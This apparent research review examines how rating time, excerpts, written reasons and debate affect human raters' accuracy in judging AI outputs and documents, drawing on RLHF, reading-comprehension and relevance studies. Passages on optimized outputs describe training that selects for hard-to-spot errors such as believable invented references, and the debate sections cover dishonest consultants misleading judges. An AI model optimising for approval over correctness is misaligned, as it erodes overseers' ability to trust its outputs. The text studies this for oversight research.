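# How Longer Rating Time and Structured Deliberation Affect the Detection of Subtle Errors

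## What raters do, and how time relates to accuracy

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater judges one output or compares two, then records a label. Most of this work concerns text, such as chatbot answers, summaries, legal memos and computer code. Some of the labels go into reports on how good a model is. Many are used in training, where they shape how the next version of the model answers.

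Raters often have only minutes per item, and in that time they can easily miss errors such as a wrong date in a long summary or a bug that appears only on one rare input. One remedy is to give them more time. Another is structured deliberation, in which raters follow a set procedure before judging, such as completing a checklist, writing down their reasons or discussing the item with other raters. Code reviewers, doctors and auditors have tried both remedies on similar errors. How much either helps depends on the type of error and on whether the output came from a process that rewards passing the rater's review.

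### From a comparison to a training signal

The best-known use of these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the standard method in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer raters prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

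Raters often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight points, but as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary signal of which answer won, which preserves little of the rater's thinking. An answer can win without being correct, because it only has to look better to the rater than the alternative.

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

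σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either, and a wider gap makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to be chosen. Suppose a hundred raters compare a sound medical answer with one that contains a wrong dose. Thirty notice the dose and choose the sound answer. If the other seventy effectively guess and split evenly, the sound answer gets 65 votes, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(65/35), or about 0.6, in its favour. The raters who missed the error make the gap smaller, but the sound answer still scores higher, and more labels will confirm this.

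Suppose that the answer with the wrong dose reads better, so that 56 of the seventy choose it. The sound answer gets 44 votes in total, the gap becomes ln(44/56), about −0.24, and a reward model that fits the votes scores the dangerous answer higher. Adding a thousand more raters of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue more generally that averaging reduces independent errors centred on the true preference but does not remove errors that persistently lean one way, which the last stage of training can amplify. They focus on stress among raters, for which they offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements. The arithmetic holds for any error that raters tend to miss in the same direction.

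### How long raters spend

Public data on the commercial labels behind the largest models is poor. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets often include timestamps but usually don't record time on task.

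Researchers who run their own studies record rating times, which range from about two minutes to over an hour. Crowdworkers in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) averaged 129 seconds per output when they marked errors in machine-generated text. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge legal work written by a language model. The instructions suggested a maximum of 20 minutes per judgment, but the median comparison of two documents took only 1.92 minutes.

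Raters in other studies took longer. Students who compared pairs of two-turn conversations for *EstLLM* (2026), a project on Estonian-language models, took a median of 2 hours and 24 minutes for 24 pairs, or about 6 minutes a pair, and had several criteria to fill in besides their overall preference. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query, and also marking the good and bad passages added little time. Comparisons took far longer in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work products. Experts spent over an hour on each one on average, with reference files to consult and detailed justifications to write.

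Most of what is known about commercial rating comes from workers' accounts. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a 2023 Bloomberg report that people who rated Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. In September 2026, International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relayed interviews by 404 Media in which a contractor who had worked for several AI firms admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random. In October 2026, Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a contractor whose client had sharply cut the time for each task; workers who ran over the limit weren't paid for the task. These anecdotes can't establish a typical time, but they make it doubtful that commercial raters generally work at the pace of the GDPval experts.

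### Measuring a rater's accuracy

Researchers score raters against a gold label, the answer they treat as correct. Label accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that match the gold label. Yang and colleagues made their gold labels by prompting the model for work of excellent, good or intermediate quality and treating that order as correct. The lawyers' comparisons matched it 66.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

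When raters judge outputs one at a time, label accuracy can look healthy while raters miss every error. If five outputs in a hundred are wrong, a rater who approves everything has a label accuracy of 95%. That rater's false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, is 100%. (Some papers call this the false positive rate.)

The false approval rate has its own weakness, which is that a rater can lower it by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a body of work on how observers pick out faint signals from noise, deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the rater can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The decision threshold is how much doubt the rater needs before rejecting. Take three imaginary raters, each of whom judges 100 wrong outputs and 100 correct ones:

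| Rater | Rejects, of 100 wrong outputs | Rejects, of 100 correct outputs | False approval rate | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 16 | 50% | 67% |
| Suspicious | 84 | 50 | 16% | 67% |
| Sharper | 84 | 16 | 16% | 84% |

The suspicious rater catches 34 more errors than the trusting one but also rejects 34 more correct outputs. The standard measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong outputs the rater rejects, F is the share of correct outputs the rater rejects, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, the trusting and suspicious raters both have a d′ of about 1, while the sharper rater has a d′ of about 2. A checklist, or even a warning that errors are common, could easily make a trusting rater suspicious, and a study that counted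 only the errors caught would report that as a success.

A rater who must choose between two outputs can't reject both, but can still be biased in other ways. In the lawyers' comparisons, the excellent document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker documents to make them the longer ones and brought 12 lawyers back for 300 comparisons. The lawyers chose the excellent document in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% before the change. If length helps a document as much as shortness hurts it, about two-thirds of the lawyers' original edge over chance came from length. This isn't a clean measure of bias, because a longer legal analysis may be more useful and the regenerated documents may have changed in other ways. Still, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quick judgments may partly reflect a shortcut like favoring length, which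 seems likely given that the median judgment took under two minutes.

### The detection curve

More time should help a rater who is still looking. The detection curve is the probability that a rater finds an error, as a function of the time spent looking. A simple form for it comes from psychologists' research on the speed-accuracy trade-off:

P(t) = k(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here t is the time spent, k is the ceiling that the curve approaches as t grows, and τ (tau) is a time constant that sets how fast the curve approaches it. The formula follows from a simple model of search, which assumes that the rater can recognise a share k of all errors and has the same chance each minute of finding any one of these that is still undiscovered. The undiscovered share of recognisable errors then decays exponentially, shrinking by a fixed fraction each minute. With τ = 4 minutes, that fraction is 22%.

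If k = 0.8 and τ = 4 minutes, values chosen for illustration, the rater finds about 31% of errors in 2 minutes, 51% in 4, 69% in 8 and 79% in 16. Detection rises by nearly 20 percentage points from 2 to 4 minutes and again from 4 to 8, but by only about half as much from 8 to 16. The rate of gain falls from 20 points per minute at the start to about 7 at 4 minutes, under 3 at 8 and under half a point at 16. When comparing two outputs, a rater who finds nothing can still guess right half the time, so these detection rates would mean a label accuracy of about 66% at 2 minutes and 89% at 16.

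The psychologists' version of the curve usually plots d′ instead of a probability and starts after a short delay. For a long document, the delay would be the time it takes to read it, so a very short time limit may improve accuracy very little. Real raters also depart from the curve because they tire or decide too early that they have finished. Raters who spend a long time on a sound output can also see faults that aren't there, so catching more errors indicates better judgment only if wrongful rejections don't rise correspondingly.

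### Errors that time can reach and errors that it can't

A search-limited error is one that the rater would recognise on reaching it. Suppose a model's summary of a forty-page lease gives the notice period as 30 days, while clause 27 of the lease sets it at 60. Anyone who compares the two will see the mismatch, so the only difficulty is finding clause 27. Extra time helps with that, and a checklist that includes "notice period" might help more, by shortening τ.

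A knowledge-limited error is one that the rater could not recognise even when looking directly at it. An answer that recommends two drugs that interact badly looks fine to a rater who knows no pharmacology, whether they spend two minutes on it or two hours. In the worked example, these errors are the 20% that raters miss however long they spend. But the same drug error is search-limited for a pharmacist, and a lay rater with a good reference book can sometimes look up what they don't know.

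The origin of an error also matters. An honest mistake is one that no process has selected for being hard to notice. For example, a model summarising an annual report might swap 2018 and 2019, and the swap could just as well have appeared in the first line as in a footnote. An optimized output comes from a process, such as RLHF, that rewards winning the judge's approval. If a model sometimes invents references, and raters catch the crude ones but miss those with a real journal's name and a believable page number, the crude ones score badly. Over many rounds of training, the crude ones disappear and the believable ones remain, even if nobody intends this.

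Selection like this could raise τ by leaving errors mainly where raters seldom look. It could also lower k by favouring errors that raters can't recognise, and experiments have found that raters approve more wrong answers after such training. Longer rating sessions would offset a higher τ but not a lower k.

### Time taken and time allowed

Comparing slow and fast labels in a log of past work doesn't reliably show how time affects accuracy, because raters choose how long to take and spend longer on hard items. Suppose raters finish easy items in 2 minutes and get 90% of them right. They spend 6 minutes on hard items and get 60% right, but would have got only 50% right if they had stopped at 2 minutes. The slow labels are less accurate than the fast ones, 60% against 90%, so the comparison would suggest that extra time lowers accuracy, even though the four extra minutes raised accuracy on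 hard items by ten percentage points. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of time, if conscientious raters are both slower and more accurate.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning time limits, preferably at random, and comparing accuracy on the same items. Even then, raters may not use all the time they are allowed. The lawyers in the legal study used about a tenth of theirs, so doubling the limit might have had no effect.

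Comparing different methods of judging raises a similar problem. Yang and colleagues also had the lawyers score documents one at a time against a rubric, an expert-written list of criteria worth points. This took a median of 4.73 minutes per document, more than twice as long as a comparison, and the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The rubrics performed badly, though the length cue helped the comparisons. This doesn't show that extra time is unhelpful, because the lawyers spent the extra minutes on a different task. About three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons were ties, so the criteria may have covered points on which the documents hardly differed.

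### Questions without a right answer

A label can only be accurate if the question has a right answer, and some preference questions don't have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of RLHF data, searched the public dataset PRISM for cases where the same person scored an identical exchange more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper classes 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no opinion to report, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. One rater, for instance, gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

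The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. But spending ten minutes thinking about the "Hello" score can't make it more accurate.

Much preference data falls somewhere between matters of taste, like the choice of a greeting, and matters of fact, like a wrong dose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, 75 comparisons in all. They picked the same side 68% of the time, and were less consistent where they had first called one response only slightly better. The experts in *GDPval*, who spent an hour per comparison, agreed with one another 71% of the time. Both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. If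 every pair had a right answer, and a rater chose it with probability a in each session, the two sessions would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 68% agreement would put accuracy at about 80% at best, ties aside. If the pairs had no right answer, the 68% only measures how stable the participants' tastes were. To measure how time affects accuracy, researchers need questions with checkable answers, such as questions about the content of a story.

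## Reading questions judged in seconds, in minutes and without a time limit

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly old science fiction stories. The texts average 5,159 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The same pool of crowdworkers answered the questions both under time pressure and at their own pace, so the dataset shows accuracy at two very different answering times. Other researchers later reused the questions to study debate and models trained with RLHF.

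### Forty-five seconds or an hour

Hurried readers could study a question and its options for as long as they liked before clicking a button to see the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. After that the text disappeared, and they had 5 seconds to answer. Unhurried readers read the whole text and answered all twenty questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

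The hurried readers got 48.2% of answers right, compared with 25% for guessing. The unhurried readers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time, but that figure is slightly inflated because their own votes helped decide the gold label. For a cleaner check, Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, and the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

Five hurried readers attempted each question, and the questions most of them got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which holds 49.9% of the dataset. These readers' accuracy on HARD can't exceed 40%, because at most two of the five answered each question correctly. Chance also affects which questions are included. A question that hurried readers have an even chance of answering correctly will end up in HARD half the time, so a fresh group of hurried readers would probably do better on the subset than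 the first group did. The new unhurried readers' majority answer was right on 89.1% of HARD questions and 97.0% of the rest.

The same pool of people did both tasks, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of the hurried readers' mistakes. Those readers had too little time to search the text, and the search usually involved more than finding a line. Unhurried readers said that 81.3% of HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context. A keyword search can find who spoke a sentence, but it is much less useful for working out why a character lied.

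The gap of more than 40 points probably overstates how much extra time helps in ordinary rating. Pang and colleagues paid the question writers a bonus for each question that most hurried readers got wrong and most unhurried readers got right, which favoured search-limited errors. A random sample of mistakes in chatbot answers would contain more that a careful reader can't recognise and more that a quick reader catches at once.

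The untimed readers also spent only three minutes per question, answering twenty in an hour, because one reading of the story served for all of them. A reader given twenty questions about twenty different stories would have to read a whole story for each label. For raters who check claims about long documents, grouping the claims by document may matter as much as the number of minutes allowed.

### Five minutes

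The simple detection curve can be drawn through these two points after an adjustment for guessing, though two points can't determine a curve's shape. If readers who haven't found the answer pick one of four options at random, an accuracy of A implies a probability of (A − 0.25)/0.75 of finding the answer. The hurried readers' 48.2% becomes 31%, and the unhurried readers' 91.2% becomes 88%. With 88% as the ceiling k and 31% as the value at 40 seconds, the time constant τ is about 93 seconds. On this curve, readers with five minutes would get about 89% of answers right.

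In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), readers had five minutes per question and answered 48.6% correctly.

The most likely explanation is the delay before the curve starts to rise. Bowman and colleagues estimate that one of these stories takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so readers with five minutes can only skim it. Readers with the same five minutes did much better, reaching 76.8% accuracy, when they could also question a language model that had access to the story. They reported asking the model for quotations that they could look up, so it helped them search the story.

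The 48.6% average comes from only four people, who answered 100 questions each and earned no bonus for right answers. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89%, because the experiment required people who couldn't do the task unaided. Including that person would raise the average to about 57%. The hurried crowdworkers, who did earn a bonus, improved from 39.5% in their first round of work to 58.4% in their last, probably because they learned better ways to search. So the two groups differ in more than their time limits, and nobody in either study had 10 or 15 minutes, the range in which accuracy may rise fastest with added time.

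### From 60 to 120 seconds

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) made the reading test more like a rating task. They kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question. Freelance writers who had read the story then wrote a short argument for one of the two answers and picked up to three supporting snippets of text. Writers earned 10 cents each time a rater chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents each time a rater chose a wrong answer they had defended. The arguments for wrong answers were thus, in a mild sense, outputs optimized for the rater's approval.

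In the main experiment, 194 crowdworkers served as raters (debate researchers call them judges). They had 90 seconds with the story and saw it alone, with both sides' snippets, or with snippets and arguments, depending on the condition. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are split by which of Pang and colleagues' readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
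|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and unhurried readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and raters who had them also finished sooner. Adding the arguments reduced the gain, perhaps partly because raters used length as a cue. An answer's popularity rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in its argument, although wrong arguments were no shorter than right ones.

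Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits with a smaller pilot group of 55 raters. In the first round, raters had 60 seconds per question. Some complained that this wasn't enough to read the arguments, so half the questions in the second round had a limit of 90 seconds. Accuracy rose very slightly. In the third round, half the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had 120, and raters tended to do slightly worse with 120. Parrish and colleagues say that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference in performance". The small gain appeared mostly among raters who had only the story, and so had the most searching to do.

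The detection curve drawn through the QuALITY figures would have predicted a rise of about 11 points between 60 and 120 seconds. That prediction fails partly because the curve leaves out the delay, and partly because many raters finished early. In the main experiment, which had a limit of 90 seconds, the median rater took 69 seconds with the story alone and 57 with snippets and arguments. A longer limit would have made little difference to many of them, as with the lawyers in the legal study.

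The raters had a financial reason to hurry. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so a rater with 65% accuracy averaged 41 cents a question. If that rater slowed down from 60 to 90 seconds per question, they would need to average 61.5 cents to keep the same hourly income, but even perfect accuracy paid only 55 cents. Slowing down would therefore have lowered the rater's hourly income as long as there were more questions to answer. A fairer test of added time would pay raters by the hour or keep them on each question until the time was up.

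Raters who took longer on average were no more accurate than the others, but they set their own pace, so this is weak evidence about the effect of added time.

### Counter-arguments and a five-minute limit

When each side makes only one argument, lies go unanswered, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to rebut the earlier arguments. They also raised the limit to five minutes per judgment, based on pilot timings, so that raters would have enough time even for long or difficult questions. The 16 raters were the more accurate half of a pilot group of 32. They judged each question twice, before and after seeing the second round of material, and could abstain.

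After the second round, raters who had only the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time and abstained on the rest. Raters who also had arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and there was no sign of a benefit.

Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses so that raters could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Without arguments, wrong answers fell from 17.5% to 13.7% and right answers fell from 74.8% to 66.7%, so raters gave up about two right answers for every wrong one they avoided. Most of this change reflects a higher threshold for answering, and there is little sign that raters got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With arguments, the figures under the new bonuses were almost the same, at 64.7% right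 and 13.3% wrong.

The five-minute raters reached roughly 75%, and raters with snippets reached roughly 73% in 90 seconds. This difference can't be attributed to the extra three and a half minutes, because the five-minute raters were a selected group and could decline the questions they found hardest.

### Debate without a time limit

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result from debate on similar questions. Their raters never saw the story. They read what two debaters wrote about it, including short quotations that the software marked as genuine, and after each round they could ask questions, request more evidence or stop. They had no time limit and were paid by the hour, but each extra round slightly lowered their leaderboard score.

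Raters chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 "consultancies", in which a rater questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the assignment wasn't random, because most of the debates came before the consultancies and the mix of participants changed in between. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for who the rater was. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, raters were right about equally often in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

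The time limit is only one of many things that separate this experiment from the two before it:

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 seconds (60 to 120 in the pilot) | 5 minutes per judgment | None |
| Access to the story | Full text | Full text | Debaters' quotations only |
| Length of exchange | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument per side | Until the rater stopped; 2.7 rounds on average |
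| Questions from the rater | No | No | Yes |
| Advocates | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Raters | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | Members of the same group as the debaters |
| Incentives for raters | Fee per question, bonus if right | Bonus that depended on stated confidence | Hourly pay and a leaderboard |
| Questions | QuALITY questions with a tempting wrong answer | The same | HARD only, with unanimous unhurried readers and more than a sentence or two of context needed |
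| Comparison condition | No arguments | No arguments | One expert, wrong half the time |

The last row shows that the studies don't contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to what raters can learn from the story and its snippets. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert for raters who can't see the story at all. Debate could easily be better than a single unreliable expert and still add nothing to what raters learn from the text. Michael and colleagues warn that the accuracies aren't comparable. They attribute debate's success in their study to the rater's questions, the hidden story and the chance of another round, which meant that a debater who lied could always be caught.

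The difference in time spent may also be smaller than "five minutes" and "no limit" suggest. The sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which would take three to six minutes to read at the pace Bowman and colleagues assume for the stories. However, raters also had to write to the debaters and sometimes had days to think between turns. In one published transcript, a rater apologises for an oversight from the week before.

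Within the experiment, raters judged debates more accurately than consultancies, even though debates gave them less to read, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4. Some raters do seem to have erred by stopping too soon. In about a quarter of the misjudged debates, or roughly six, the rater decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in such cases. That is plausible, but their tally covers only mistaken judgments, so it can't show how often a second round would have changed the outcome. An experiment that assigned the number of rounds at random could measure this.

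The choice of comparison also matters in later work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that no known oversight method had beaten simply letting people consult a modern frontier model that is free to give the answer it favours. That is a harder test than a consultant who is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. However, the judges had also spent longer on the question by then, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the extra thought.

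Consultancy gives an early indication of how raters without a time limit cope with someone who is trying to mislead them. When the human consultant argued for the wrong answer, raters accepted it 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that raters judged wrongly, the rater had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More time with the transcript wouldn't have helped, because the evidence wasn't in it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a similar weakness with language models as judges. The judges became less accurate as the experimenters selected consultants' arguments more strongly for persuasiveness, but more accurate when debaters' arguments were selected in the same way.

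## Relevance labels made under time limits and with written reasons

Search engines depend on labels much like the ones that train chatbots. A rater reads a query, usually with a short description of what the searcher wants, then looks at a document and records whether it is relevant. Developers use these labels to compare search engines and to train the models that rank results. A label often takes less than half a minute, so researchers can collect thousands of them. Several groups have set the rating time instead of leaving it to the rater.

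Most of the gold labels come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly research programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose assessors judge documents for each query. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) compared the labels TREC assessors gave to near-identical documents for the same query. Among pairs with at least one "relevant" label, 15% to 19% had conflicting labels. Assessors who mislabel about one relevant document in ten would produce conflicts at roughly that rate. With that error rate, even a perfect rater with unlimited time might match only about 90% of the gold labels on relevant documents.

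### From three seconds to fifty

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge documents under different time limits. They concluded that time limits improve the labels and that 25 to 30 seconds per document is best. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full, and the details support a narrower claim than the paper's.

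The workers, in the United States and India, placed mostly news articles on a four-point relevance scale. The experimenters took a majority vote and measured its agreement with the gold labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

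When workers had no time limit, the median label took 13 seconds. About 80% took less than 35 seconds, though a few took around ten minutes. Kappa was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers.

Another group of workers judged eight documents under shrinking time limits, two each at 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds. Each document disappeared when the time ran out, but the worker could still answer. At the four limits, kappa was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 for the American workers and 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35 for the Indian workers. Everyone started with the 30-second limit, so the low scores there probably reflect unfamiliarity with the task. The labels at 3 seconds were still poor, even though practice should have helped by then.

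Maddalena and co-workers then reused the documents from the unlimited experiment and kept the time limit constant within each session. The limit made almost no difference. Averaged over the two countries, kappa was 0.50 with a 15-second limit, 0.48 with a 30-second limit and about 0.49 without one. The thesis reports a clearer gain against TREC's original labels, which only distinguish relevant from irrelevant. But the unlimited scores it uses for that comparison, 0.28 and 0.24, are well below the majority-vote scores in its table, 0.34 and 0.36. Compared with the scores in the table, the gain from a 15-second limit is at most 0.02.

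The best results came from an experiment in which workers saw each document for a fixed period and couldn't answer before it ended. The workers' viewing times always added up to 150 seconds per document, so shorter periods allowed more workers to vote.

| Seconds on screen | Workers per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
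| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Averaged over the two countries, kappa is highest at 25 and 30 seconds, but the peak is uncertain. The experiment's five queries suggest that it used the same 40 documents as the unlimited one. If so, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.1, which could explain many of the differences between durations. The fall after 30 seconds may also be due to having fewer voters. With three workers at every duration, Maddalena found that quality rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off.

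Maddalena's explanation for the benefit of limits is that too much time encourages distraction or attracts lazy workers. That may be true of the few who took ten minutes, but a simple cap should have dealt with them too, and it barely helped. Requiring an exact viewing time also set a minimum. When workers chose their own pace, more than 70% of labels took less than 25 seconds, so a compulsory 25 or 30 seconds gave most workers longer with the document than they would have taken. The experiment best known for the benefits of limiting time may therefore show a benefit of making hasty raters slow down. This reading is also tentative, because it compares separate experiments and workers may have looked away while they waited.

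Agreement was clearly lower for two technical queries, one on ultraviolet damage to the eyes and one on carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena suggests that short time limits suit general topics better. But the best viewing time for the two technical queries was about the same as for the others, as one would expect if some of the errors came from a lack of knowledge.

### Excerpts in place of whole articles

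*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes a more controlled test, run in a laboratory at the University of Waterloo. Each of the 48 participants, nearly all of them students, judged 120 New York Times articles. They had 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article and saw either the full text or one paragraph that software had picked as most likely to be relevant. Every participant worked under all six conditions, in a balanced order. Half the articles were relevant, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

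| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Excerpt | 72% | 71% | 73% |

Quadrupling the limit raised average accuracy from 70% to 72%, which wasn't statistically significant. With 1,920 labels per limit, the true effect would probably lie between a loss of one point and a gain of five if the labels were independent. That range allows for a small benefit, but not one close to the gap of more than 40 points on the reading questions. Extra time may matter less here because news articles are short, and a rater can often tell what one is about from the headline and a few paragraphs.

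Raters with an excerpt and 15 seconds were as accurate as raters with the full article and a minute. The excerpt spared them from searching the article, much as the snippets did in the debate experiments. However, Rahbariasl trained the software that chose the excerpts on the official labels, so it probably chose better paragraphs than it could for a new query. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), a related study with 60 participants, also found that a 15-second limit or an excerpt sped up judging without a significant loss of quality. Participants liked excerpts with a 60-second limit best.

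Something other than reading time seems to have held accuracy near 70%. The gold labels may have been inconsistent, or raters may have forgotten detailed conditions in the queries. For example, an article was relevant to the human smuggling query only if the incident involved at least ten people. A rater who forgets that condition will approve an article about six people whether they read for 15 seconds or 60, so a checklist would probably help more than another minute of reading.

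### Slow labels and wrong labels

*Time to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error* (Smucker and Jethani, 2012) reports an earlier experiment with 48 participants, in which people typically took longer over labels they got wrong than over those they got right. The paper proposes using judging time to pick out labels that need a second look.

The extra time may not have caused the errors, since raters also spend longer on hard items. A study of eight students by Wang (2011), described by Rahbariasl, fits this account. The students took longer on documents they found difficult and labeled them less accurately, yet speed and accuracy had no detectable correlation. In Maddalena's experiments, by contrast, crowdworkers without a time limit produced their best labels in roughly 5 to 25 seconds and worse ones at both extremes. Very slow labels probably include some for hard documents and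 some from distracted workers, and very fast ones probably include careless clicks, which a system that flagged only slow labels would miss.

### Copying out the evidence

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested whether raters do better when they have to give a reason. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged 700 web pages against queries such as "dogs for adoption". In the basic task, workers only picked a label from a four-point scale. In the excerpt task, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the label. In about 10% of cases, the page had no suitable text to quote, for example because it was mostly pictures, and they typed a set phrase instead. In the review task, other workers saw an earlier worker's label and excerpt, confirmed or changed the label, and explained why.

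Each version produced 3,500 labels, five per page, or about 10,500 in all. Every label paid five cents, and the researchers didn't screen the workers. Accuracy is for the simple distinction between relevant and irrelevant pages:

| Task | Smallest team | Five workers per page |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65% (one worker) | 86% |
| Label and excerpt | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Label and excerpt, then review | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% (one worker and four reviewers) |

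One of the researchers judged 200 of the pages without seeing the gold labels and agreed with the labels on 95% of them. A careful reader could therefore judge most pages correctly, and most of the crowdworkers' errors did not come from a lack of knowledge.

The 65% accuracy for single workers is hard to reconcile with the other results. If 35% of individual labels were wrong but the majority was wrong on only 14% of pages, workers must have disagreed in at least 31% of pairs of labels on the same page. The reported kappa of 0.61 implies disagreement in at most about 20% of pairs. McDonnell and colleagues may have calculated the single-worker figure differently, for instance by averaging over workers, which would give a lot of weight to people who did only one task. The rise in majority accuracy from 86% to 92% is probably a more reliable measure of the benefit than the 15-point rise for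 single workers.

Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds per label when they had to copy an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments* (McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, reports this two-second difference as no increase. The comparison covers only these experienced workers, who made up 8% of the workforce and produced about half the labels. Even they were slower at first, and their times fell more gradually when they had to copy an excerpt. People who found the copying slow may also have quit before their twentieth task, leaving a faster group in the comparison.

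Other evidence on how much work giving reasons adds is mixed. McDonnell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) in which two trusted annotators took about twice as long when they also marked their reasons. The 2025 study of feedback on text spans cites the same experiment as evidence that giving reasons adds little burden.

### Reading, deterrence and checking

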